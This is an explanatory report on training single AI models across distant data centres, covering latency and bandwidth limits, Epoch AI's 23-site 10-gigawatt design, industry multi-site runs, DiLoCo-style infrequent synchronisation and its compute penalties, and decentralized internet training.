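Researchers also disagree about whether small models trained on extra data make division easier or harder. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider them harder to divide because they need more updates and have smaller matrices to split. Bergsma and colleagues found that they can train faster because extra data raises the critical batch size. In their large-batch experiments, models with 266 million weights and 80 tokens per weight took less time and compute than models with 610 million weights and 20 tokens per weight. Which size is faster depends on how well the developer can divide the model itself.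 If chips could compute all of a model's layers at once, large models with fewer updates would finish first, but layers have to run in order, which reduces that advantage.

At the upper end of the table, cost would probably stop developers before data movement did. Even a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars at late-2024 rental prices.

### How the three-year forecast stands

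In 2024 Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the lower limit in "around 3 years". The largest known model at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and compute was growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. At that rate, reaching the limit would take 3.7 to 4.3 years, which means 2028 or early 2029 rather than late 2027.

No known run has come close enough to test the limit. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the 2024 figure and a fortieth of the limit. At fivefold annual growth, runs would take 2.3 years to get from that size to the limit. Developers publish little about their training, so larger runs may exist.

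The limit may also have risen. The 2024 baseline had eight chips per server, whereas Epoch AI's later 10-gigawatt sketch has 72, which allows more of the heavy traffic to stay on fast links. Epoch AI also expects much of the compute in very large runs to go into generating training data and into reinforcement learning, both of which are easier to divide than training on a fixed body of text. The 2 × 10^28 FLOP limit therefore doesn't establish a date when progress will stop.

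### Limits inside a single building

A developer that moves all its machines to one campus still faces these limits, because none of the calculations involves a long-distance connection. Half of the 9 microseconds in the latency wall comes from a single chip, since an A100 takes at least 4.5 microseconds for even a very small matrix multiplication. The other half allows for connections within one cluster. The delay in fetching numbers from memory also arises inside the chip. A forecast should therefore not assume that only divided sites lose efficiency as they grow.

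The delay that distance adds to a training run depends on which exchanges between chips have to cross it. In the example with 200,000 updates, suppose the chips are at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart, so that each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds. If the sites divide the work by data, they exchange gradients once per update, which adds about 17 minutes over the whole run. If they divide each matrix multiplication, they have to communicate 400 times per update, which adds at least 4.6 days and sends far more data over the link.

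## Training one model across distant data centres

Even if distance adds only minutes to a training run, building two sites is more trouble than building one, and the main reason for developers to do it anyway is electricity.

### Why power pushes developers apart

The largest AI sites now need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Colossus 2 contains 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 440,000 of the newer GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. A rack of 72 GB200s draws about 132 kilowatts, and at that rate the racks in Colossus 2 need about 1 gigawatt before cooling. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio had 471 megawatts for its computers in October 2026 and should pass 1 gigawatt in 2028. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plan has since grown to more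 than 3 gigawatts.

If the trend continues, training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, which is more than any US power plant produces. John Ketchum, head of the utility NextEra, said in 2024 that some sites could readily take 1 gigawatt but that 5 would "take some work". Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid also take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. In that time, fivefold annual growth would make the largest training run about 1,600 times bigger.

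Companies avoid some of the wait for grid power by installing their own generators, but in late 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would get more than a gigawatt this way. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. The highest-capacity lines in the US carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

The grid as a whole has more spare capacity. Utilities build for peak demand, so many power plants stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts of data centres if those data centres cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. But this capacity is scattered, and the largest amount Epoch AI found in one place was about 800 megawatts, at a gas plant in Maryland.

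### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt training run puts data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern US and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each plant has 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, for a total of 10.03 gigawatts, so the design would need nearly all of their spare capacity. The plants are only examples, and their owners might not sell the power.

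The advantage of splitting the load this way comes from building where the grid already has spare generating capacity. Splitting alone would not avoid the connection queue, because every site is above the 200-megawatt threshold.

Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 racks holding 3.7 million chips. Epoch AI assumes the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, which is within the usual range for large runs. In about 100 days they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The hypothetical model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion weights and uses 4 trillion of them for each token. It trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, which may not be available. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens will be available in 2030, including images, audio and video.

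The sites divide the work by data. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run takes 1.8 million updates of about 4.8 seconds each. The sites then have to combine their gradients, and two things determine how long this takes:

signal delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

transmission time = 72 trillion weights × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

Six petabits (6 million gigabits) a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The whole exchange of gradients takes about 220 milliseconds, just under 5% of the time spent computing. If the chips stopped computing during each exchange, the run would take about 4.5 days longer, within the 5 days that Epoch AI was prepared to accept. In practice the delay could be shorter, because the sites could send the gradients for some layers while still computing others.

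Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres, and the racks would cost another $150 billion. Even at ten times the estimated cost, the network would add less than 2% to the total.

The same calculation shows which assumptions the result depends on. The table gives the extra time if the sites never compute and communicate at the same time.

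| Version of the design | Extra time on a 100-day run |
|---|---|
| As Epoch AI describes it | 4.5 days |
| Twice the distance | 5.1 days |
| Half the bandwidth | 8.6 days |
| 4 trillion weights, all used for every token | 0.7 days |
| Batches of 63 million tokens | 79 days |
| Batches of 63 million tokens, three times the bandwidth | 32 days |

The distance between data centres hardly matters, and neither does a modest error in the assumed bandwidth. The type of model matters more, because a mixture-of-experts model has to exchange gradients for all its weights even though each token uses only a small share of them.

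Batch size matters most. The batch of 1.1 billion tokens is an extrapolation, and with batches of 63 million tokens, the largest that DeepSeek-V3 used, the sites would have to synchronise about 17 times as often. Extra bandwidth would help only up to a point, because the racks at the smallest site have network ports for 44 petabits a second, and this capacity has to cover traffic with two neighbouring sites as well as traffic within the site. Beyond that point, the developer would have to overlap communication with computing or synchronise less often.

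### Why the design exceeds an earlier limit

In 2025, Epoch AI designed a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 2.5 times the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to fall. Epoch AI had helped to publish that limit in 2024.

The main difference is again the batch size. Under the 2024 baseline, a run this large would have used batches of about 30 million tokens, while those in the later design are about 35 times larger. Since the limit rises with the square of the batch size, a batch only 1.6 times larger than the baseline would have raised the limit to 5 × 10^28. The newer racks also connect 72 chips with fast links, instead of eight.

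The later run is also harder to divide between chips because its matrices are smaller. The 2024 analysis assumed 20 training tokens for each weight, but the later design has 500 for each weight used to process a given token. For the same training compute, it therefore uses about a fifth as many weights per token as it would at the 2024 ratio.

Epoch AI examined only the links between sites. It assumed that engineers had already solved coordination within each site, and did not check whether chips could handle this division at full scale. The sites would not be unusually large by current standards. An average one would have about 160,000 chips and the largest about 286,000, while Colossus 2 has 550,000. But each chip would process only about 300 tokens per update, compared with about 1,000 in the training of Falcon-180B, though each token would require over 20 times as much arithmetic. Nobody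 has publicly shown 30% efficiency on millions of chips. The largest entry in the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an independent test of training speed, used 10,240.

If the assumption is wrong, a single 10-gigawatt campus would also be inefficient, because each chip would still have 300 tokens to work on. The uncertainty is therefore a reason to doubt that runs of this size will be efficient anywhere, but it has little bearing on whether to build one site or 23.

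### What developers have trained across several sites

Google has been training single models across data centres the longest. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* describes how Google trained the first Gemini model in several data centres, using groups of 4,096 chips that each held one copy of the model. The groups synchronised after every update, as in Epoch AI's design. Google also divided the data among groups of chips to train Gemini 2.5. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 2.5 needed 20 to 200 megawatts, most likely about 40, and suspects that the chips were in two to four neighbouring buildings. These runs show that the method works for leading models, but the distances were either short or undisclosed, and the runs used much less power than a large campus now has.

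The best public measurement over a long distance comes from NVIDIA. In 2025 the company trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 chips in Chicago. It then trained the model on the same number of chips split between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Together, the two sites processed data at more than 96% of the single site's speed.

NVIDIA limited the traffic by adding up gradients in three steps. The chips at each site first combined their own gradients, then the sites exchanged the results, and each site distributed the totals to its chips. The software also split the messages into pieces and sent them while the chips were computing. Losing 4% of speed is equivalent to a delay of about nine days at fivefold annual growth.

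In NVIDIA's test, messages took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, about twice the minimum for light in 1,000 kilometres of fibre. If real routes also doubled Epoch AI's signal delay, its 100-day training run would take only 12 hours longer. The test was small, with only two sites and less than a thousandth of the chips in the 10-gigawatt design. NVIDIA also sells the equipment it tested.

Microsoft has built a much larger system but has published less about how well it works. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta opened in October 2025 with a dedicated fibre connection to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for building the sites so far apart. The company says the linked sites can do in weeks what would otherwise take months, but it has not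 named a model trained across both.

The sites may not need to do the same job at once. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes a system that assigns each phase of the work to sites according to the latency and bandwidth that phase needs. One site could therefore do the initial training while another generated data for it.

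The most important new case from 2026 is Meta's Prometheus, which consists of 27 data centres on six campuses, according to Kan and colleagues. Five campuses are within 6 kilometres of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometres away. But Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that some buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart.

In October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it says it trained at Prometheus. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models*. The leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A cluster spread over several campuses can therefore produce a model close to the best available, but Meta has not disclosed which parts of the training ran across campuses.

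Kan and colleagues suggest that the initial training may have stayed within one region, where it can run synchronously, while reinforcement learning spreads easily over many. They write that distance forces Meta to use asynchronous methods, in which some machines continue without waiting for others, because a signal needs at least half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres. But that delay cannot by itself prevent synchronous training, since NVIDIA's test worked with a delay about 20 times longer by keeping the frequent exchanges within each site. If Meta does train asynchronously, the more likely cause is limited bandwidth or a way of dividing the model that needs frequent messages.

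Bandwidth between Meta's buildings is already in the range that Epoch AI's design requires. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) reports 16 to 48 petabits a second between a pair of regions, well above the design's 6 petabits, but does not give a distance for those links. Kan and colleagues give a lower figure of about 22 petabits a second for the whole cluster, counting both directions. Even these links could become a bottleneck, because the local networks can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the connecting layer can accept. Meta plans to connect its next large campuses over distances of up to 2,000 kilometres.

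Smaller companies can now buy such connections too. In July 2026, the networking company DriveNets (2026) announced that it had joined two clusters 52 miles apart at 111 terabits a second. At that speed, sending the gradients would take about 50 milliseconds for NVIDIA's 340-billion-weight model and about 10 seconds for Epoch AI's imagined model, twice as long as that model's computing would take. DriveNets called the project the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind, but the distance and speed are the company's own figures.

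### The case for one campus

A long link between data centres adds another part that can fail, and large clusters already fail often. In the first phase of Prometheus, Meta's training jobs suffered about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, according to figures relayed by ServerNews in *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta*. Meta cut this by 99% within a year, to about 11 a day. At that rate, a cluster of a million chips would still have about one interruption a minute.

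Meta keeps eight of the 72 chips in each group, or 11%, in reserve so that it can recover quickly from failures. This is more than twice the 5% loss that Epoch AI allowed for synchronisation between distant sites. Most of the loss from unreliability therefore arises inside the data centres. Data parallelism also helps contain faults, because a failure stops one copy of the model while the others keep working. But a cut cable could remove a whole site from the run, forcing the developer to pause or continue with smaller batches.

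The $410 million also excludes the cost of permits. A developer building in several states has to satisfy different regulators and find skilled workers in each place, and the fibre between the sites needs its own permits.

A single campus also leaves engineers freer to change their methods, because it can run any method that works across distant sites and some that don't. NVIDIA explains that when a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens between chips, small delays accumulate until adding chips no longer makes training faster. Developers can avoid this by keeping all the experts within each site, as Epoch AI's design does. A future method that needed constant communication among all the chips would favour developers with all their chips in one place. So far, the growing use of reinforcement learning and generated training data has made distance less of a problem.

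Companies' preference for giant data centres doesn't prove that spreading out training wastes a substantial amount of compute, although Transformer draws that conclusion. Reliability, permits and flexibility could explain the preference even if the waste were as small as in NVIDIA's test. Epoch AI expects companies to secure the largest sites they can and to join them only when they have no other way to get more power. The developer Crusoe, for instance, says that its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. Meta is doing both, with five campuses of more than a gigawatt each and plans for long-distance links between them.

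### How much earlier could advanced AI arrive?

Suppose that power limited every training run to 1 gigawatt. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 100 days at that power would provide 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times as much as the largest known run. Developers who reached that limit could improve their models only through better algorithms, more efficient chips or longer training. A developer able to join ten 1-gigawatt sites could use ten times as much power.

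The delay formula gives the time the restricted developer would need to make up the difference, but *g* here is the slower growth still possible under the limit. The table shows three possibilities. The last assumes, for illustration, that chips do 40% more computation per unit of energy each year.

| Extra compute from joining sites | Algorithms double the value of compute each year (*g* = 2) | Algorithms triple it (*g* = 3) | Algorithms triple it and chips improve by 40% (*g* = 4.2) |
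|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 times | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 2 times | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

Losing 5% to communication between sites would shorten these gains by less than a month. The figures are still upper bounds, because a developer cannot fill ten sites with chips on the day it reaches the limit. If a given level of AI needs ten times the effective compute of the largest 1-gigawatt run, and better algorithms triple the value of compute each year, the restricted developer reaches that level in 2.1 years. The other developer reaches it in 0.85 years if its effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, so joining sites saves about 15 months. If that level of AI needs no more than a 1-gigawatt run, joining sites saves no time.

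The 1-gigawatt limit is also too low as a forecast. Colossus 2 is already near it, and Meta had 1.5 gigawatts under construction at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in July 2026. If single campuses reach 5 gigawatts, linking two for a total of 10 only doubles the available compute, a gain of six months to a year.

Chips or money may also run out before power does. The 10-gigawatt design needs 3.7 million chips and about $240 billion for chips and buildings. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, 2 million chips and $200 billion. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, and that power would be the harder problem. But the leading companies cannot indefinitely increase their chip use faster than the world's chip supply grows.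 If a shortage of chips or money limited a developer to 3 gigawatts, joining 1-gigawatt sites would gain it about one year instead of two.

Some forecasts, such as *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, assume that developers cannot join sites efficiently. That paper considers a case in which the infrastructure for the generation after GPT-5 takes four years to assemble, so the number of chips in a run grows only tenfold, or 1.8 times a year. Efficient multi-site training would weaken the conclusion that scaling will slow if the delay came from waiting for power at one location, but it would make little difference if the delay came from manufacturing chips or raising money.

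Linking sites might matter more once takeoff has begun. If processing took the usual 55 months, a developer that applied for a large grid connection at the start of a three-year takeoff would still be waiting when the takeoff ended. Linking campuses that already had power would be a faster way to enlarge a training run. But the developer would have to take the chips from other work, including the experiments and automated researchers driving the takeoff.

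## Training with infrequent synchronisation, and what it costs

Google, NVIDIA and Epoch AI's imagined developer all synchronise their sites after every update, which is practical only with fast dedicated fibre. A developer with slower connections can let each site train alone for a while and exchange results occasionally. *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication; Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of this method that most later work builds on. The method removes nearly all the traffic between sites, but it produces a slightly different model from ordinary training. The effect on a forecast depends on how much extra compute the developer needs to make up any loss of quality.

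### The algorithm

Suppose a developer has *M* groups of machines, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Every group starts with a copy of the same weights and its own share of the data.
2. Each group trains its copy alone for *H* updates, called inner steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is called an outer gradient.
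4. The groups exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average to the starting weights. It has momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier outer updates.
6. Every group replaces its copy with the result.

In symbols, with θ for the weights and *m* for the group:

outer gradient of group *m* = θ(start) − θ*m*(after *H* steps)

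θ(new) = outer optimiser applied to θ(start) and the average outer gradient

An outer gradient has one number for each weight, like an ordinary gradient, so each exchange involves about as much data as before. But exchanges happen only once every *H* updates, which cuts total traffic by a factor of about *H*.

The result differs from ordinary training because the copies of the model diverge between synchronisations. In ordinary data parallelism, all the groups compute gradients for the same weights, so the average is the gradient that a single machine would compute from the whole batch. In DiLoCo this is true only of the first inner step. After that, each group computes gradients for its own version of the model, and the average of the accumulated changes is generally not the gradient of any function. Researchers have no theory that predicts how good the final model will be, so they have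 to train models both ways and compare them.

### Larger models lose less

Douillard and colleagues reported that training across eight groups performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. Epoch AI describes the same results as showing a small loss of performance. These early experiments and later work by another team covered models of at most 1.1 billion weights.

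Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how the comparison changes with model size. They trained models with one, two, four and eight groups, exchanging results every 30 steps and using 20 tokens of data per weight. The table gives the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text.

| Weights | Ordinary training | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Compute needed with 8 groups (ordinary = 1) |
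|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 | 2.2 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 | 1.6 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 | 1.4 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 | 1.25 |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – | – |

The last column is a conversion from loss to compute. For ordinary training, Charles and colleagues found that loss falls with the number of weights to the power 0.0953. Since compute grows with the square of the number of weights, making up for a worse loss takes

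*p* = (loss with DiLoCo / loss with ordinary training)^(2/0.0953)

times as much compute. The exponent is about 21, so a loss only 1% higher costs 23% more compute.

With eight groups, DiLoCo needs 2.2 times as much compute as ordinary training for the smallest model, and 1.25 times as much at 2.4 billion weights. With two groups, it slightly beats ordinary training from 2.4 billion weights upwards.

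DiLoCo's advantage over ordinary training is partly due to a weak baseline. Even with a single group, which has no other group to exchange results with, DiLoCo beats ordinary training at every size. The gain comes from the outer optimiser's momentum, which a developer with one campus could also use. Two groups only match a single group at 10 billion weights.

It is also unclear whether the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. With four groups, the loss was 0.26% above ordinary training at 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that four groups should have reached a lower loss than ordinary training at around 4 billion. The mismatch may be due to the settings, because the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each model up to 2.4 billion weights but used predicted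 values for the two largest.

DiLoCo also works with larger batches. In the fitted formula, the best batch size grows as the number of groups raised to the power 0.34, so eight groups can use batches twice as large as a single group's and need half as many updates. A developer with enough chips could therefore finish sooner this way even if bandwidth were plentiful.

In separate tests, Charles and colleagues varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300. Exchanging after every step gave the worst results. Among the longer intervals, loss rose as exchanges became rarer, but less so for larger models. They also simulated the bandwidth needed to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, while keeping the chips computing at least half the time. In the simulation, ordinary training needed 324 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo needed 4.3 when it exchanged every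 100 steps and 1.7 when it exchanged every 300.

### Smaller messages, spread out in time

Plain DiLoCo cuts total traffic but not peak traffic. The connection is idle for *H* steps and then has to carry a number for every weight in the model while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that lowers the peak by splitting the weights into fragments and synchronising them at different times. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. They also round each number they send to 4 bits, instead of the usual 16 or 32. According to Epoch AI, the combination needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism.

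Simple rounding cannot go much below four bits without raising the loss sharply. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) compared several levels of rounding on a model with 2 billion weights. Compared with 16 bits, four bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, although the average score on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4. Two bits raised the loss by 32%, and one bit by 83%.

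### Training that continues through failures

In Streaming DiLoCo the groups still advance in step, so one broken group can hold up the rest. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoids this by letting each group train at its own pace and send fragments to a central program, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The program merges what it has received from the working groups, giving more weight to those that have processed more data. A group that breaks down can later copy the current model from a working one and rejoin.

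The team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of each cluster's capacity goes into useful training. The ordinary method simulated here can continue with fewer chips after a failure, but all the chips have to stop while the system reorganises itself.

| Chips | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups | Gain in useful computation |
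|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% | 1.1 times |
| 600,000 | 69% | 94% | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% | 1.5 times |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% | 2.0 times |

The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily and calls it aggressive, but it is not far from rates seen in practice. Meta's Prometheus improved to about 11 interruptions a day for every 8,000 chips, or one per chip every two years. Halving the failure rate has roughly the same effect as halving the number of chips, so at Meta's rate a cluster of 1.2 million chips would gain a factor of about 1.4.

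These figures come from a simulator, since the team's real runs used only thousands of chips. To see whether failures harm the model, the team removed chips from real training runs in the pattern the simulator produced. A model with 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens by eight groups of chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests both without failures and with the failures simulated for a 1.2-million-chip cluster. Ordinary training without failures scored 70.1. On image tests, the model averaged 58.8 without failures and 58.6 with them, compared with 58.7 for ordinary training. The team also found little difference between Decoupled DiLoCo and ordinary training for models with 2 and 9 billion weights.

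The 5-billion-weight run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less than Grok 4. It supports the finding that infrequent synchronisation does little harm to larger models, but the evidence covers only scales far below the frontier.

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups in four regions of the United States. With infrequent synchronisation, training ran about as fast as it did with all eight groups in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same connections was at least 10 to 20 times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because nobody had reserved bandwidth for the run. NVIDIA showed that ordinary training lost only 4% of its speed over suitable links between Chicago and Virginia.

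### Why more groups make the model worse

The Decoupled DiLoCo Team noticed that outer gradients from different groups are almost perpendicular. The average of *M* perpendicular arrows of length *R* has length *R*/√*M*, so averaging eight groups leaves an update about a third as long as each group's own, and averaging 10,000 would leave one a hundredth as long. The team corrected for this by averaging lengths and directions separately. With 16 groups, the correction raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6. This was still below the 37.6 achieved with eight groups, although the team expects larger models and more data to reduce the difference.

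Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, compare the problem to merging models trained for different tasks. Changes that help one model can undo changes that help another, and the conflict gets worse with more models or longer separate training. Their method, IsoLoCo, adapts a remedy from that field that splits each layer's combined update into independent directions and gives every direction the same strength. IsoLoCo beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of groups, and it substantially narrowed the gap to ordinary training. They tested up to 128 groups, though their main comparison across group numbers used a model with only 178 million weights.

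Part of the penalty therefore comes from a crude way of combining updates, which researchers can improve. But a better formula does not help when messages fail to arrive. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the slowest link limits the speed of the usual way of averaging, and that one failed link can force all the groups to restart the exchange. Its alternative is gossip, in which groups average their results in random pairs. Each round roughly halves the remaining disagreement, measured as squared distance from the average, and a missed exchange only makes the averaging less complete.

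Gossip leaves the copies further apart. In a simplified mathematical model, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues show that the expected squared distance between two copies is at most

2 × (learning rate)² × (gradient noise) × *H* × *F*

where *F* is 1 for ordinary DiLoCo and 2 for a version that averages all the groups in the background and never makes them wait. Removing the wait has the same effect on this bound as doubling the number of steps between exchanges. In experiments with up to about a billion weights, the chips spent much more of their time computing than under DiLoCo, while the models' progress ranged from "comparable" to nearly identical. The distance between copies did not reliably predict which method trained best, however, so the formula is a poor guide to the compute penalty.

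Google's team found a similar trade-off in a test with chips of different speeds. Updating the shared model as soon as any one group of chips sent its results kept every chip busy, but the average image score was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when all the groups waited for each other. Adding a short grace period for other groups to send their results raised the score to 37.0 and still left no chips idle.

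### From 8 groups to 10,000

Epoch AI used the results from Charles and colleagues to estimate the penalty for a much larger number of groups. It reads them as showing that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then for 10,000 groups

log₈(10,000) = 4.43

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

so training would need about six times as much compute as on a single site.

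A slightly different reading of the same data gives a larger number. Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo runs, in which loss is proportional to

(number of weights)^−0.0985 × (number of groups)^0.0116

The compute required to reach a given loss grows with the number of groups to the power 2 × 0.0116/0.0985, or 0.236. Training therefore takes 1.6 times as much compute with eight groups as with one, and 8.8 times as much with 10,000.

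Both calculations assume the same penalty for models of every size, but the measured penalty for eight groups shrank steadily as the models grew. Charles and colleagues tested four formulas on held-out results, and the one with a constant penalty predicted worst. The best one lets the effect of extra groups depend on model size, but its exponent changes in direct proportion to the number of groups, which cannot continue up to 10,000 groups. The data therefore do not support any particular formula for that many groups.

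The extrapolation also extends to 10,000 groups, 1,250 times the largest number in the data. All the groups share one batch, so if they divided DeepSeek-V3's largest batch of 63 million tokens, each would get 6,300 tokens per step, or about three of the text sequences in these experiments. Gradients from so little text are very noisy. The true penalty could be well above six if noise overwhelms the updates, or well below six if large models and better merging keep reducing it.

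### What the penalty means for timing

The next table converts these penalties into delay with the same formula as before.

| Arrangement | Compute relative to ordinary training | Delay if physical compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if effective compute grows 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 10 billion weights | 0.96 | 9 days earlier | 5 days earlier |
| 4 groups, 10 billion weights | 1.06 | 2 weeks | 8 days |
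| 8 groups, 2.4 billion weights | 1.25 | 1.7 months | 1 month |
| 8 groups, Epoch AI's reading | 1.5 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 10,000 groups, Epoch AI's extrapolation | 6 | 1.1 years | 8 months |
| 10,000 groups, formula from Charles and colleagues | 8.8 | 1.3 years | 10 months |

If growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the pace of AI chip sales, the sixfold penalty would mean a delay of about two years.

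A single group can be a whole building of 100,000 chips on fast connections, so a company joining its own data centres would have perhaps 2 to 25 groups. Only a project that combined thousands of small, poorly connected clusters would face the sixfold penalty.

For a large company, gains in reliability could outweigh the penalty. If the simulation is accurate for a cluster of 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo would provide 1.5 times as much useful computation as ordinary training. That would offset even Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for eight groups, and the training runs on real chips suggest the penalty is smaller. Better recovery software for ordinary training would reduce this advantage.

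Loose synchronisation also makes it easier to borrow idle chips for a few hours, which could matter during a takeoff, when other work competes for them. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tested this by raising the number of groups of chips from 4 to 16 for parts of a run, keeping total computation fixed. Training took 62% as long as it did with 4 groups throughout. Ordinary training gained less from the same extra chips, taking 80% as long as it did without them, because it had to stop and send the whole model to the new machines. When the extra chips only doubled the cluster, ordinary training saved no time, while DiLoCo took 75% as long.

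Whether a company should use DiLoCo between large sites depends on what more bandwidth would cost. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the 23 sites would spend an extra 79 days exchanging gradients if batches could be no larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Exchanging every 30 updates would cut this to less than 3 days. But if each site were a separate group, the run would need 1.8 times as much compute under Epoch AI's rule, or 84 more days on the same chips. A similar extrapolation from the measured penalty of 1.25 for eight groups gives 1.4 times the compute, or 40 more days. Tripling the bandwidth would reduce the delay to 32 days without changing how the model trains, and the original network accounts for less than 1% of the project's cost. DiLoCo would be clearly better only if its penalty nearly disappears in very large models. Google's results suggest it might, but they only cover models up to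 9 billion weights, and the model in Epoch AI's design is 8,000 times larger.

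## Pooling many small machines over the internet

A company that joins its own data centres can lay fibre between them. Volunteers and small firms have to use the connections they already have, and a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch AI worked out how long ordinary data parallelism would take at that speed for a model like DeepSeek-V3:

number of updates = 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000

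time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion weights × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

total = 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 is there because each machine has to send its own gradients and receive the combined ones. The 5,000 years is the time needed to move data and doesn't include computing.

DiLoCo greatly reduces this time by having machines exchange results less often. If they do so once every 500 updates, the 5,000 years fall to about ten, and rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 leaves a little over one. Developers can also send only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest known training run completed over the internet. The run divided the model's weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. Each block therefore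 took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants added the changes they had not sent to the next round, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

### Splitting a model among small machines

These methods save bandwidth but not memory, because every participant still needs a complete copy of the model. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, hardware that few volunteers have. Cruz's *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival project by the developer Macrocosmos, puts the price of renting them at about $50 an hour.

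SWARM, a method from 2023, gets round this with a form of pipeline parallelism, so each machine needs room for only a few layers. Several machines hold the same layers, so a machine can send its results to whichever of them is free. The method suits large models better than small ones. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic, so communication takes a smaller share of the time. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024), an essay from the company Pluralis, reports that methods of this kind trained a model with 1.3 billion weights over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed.

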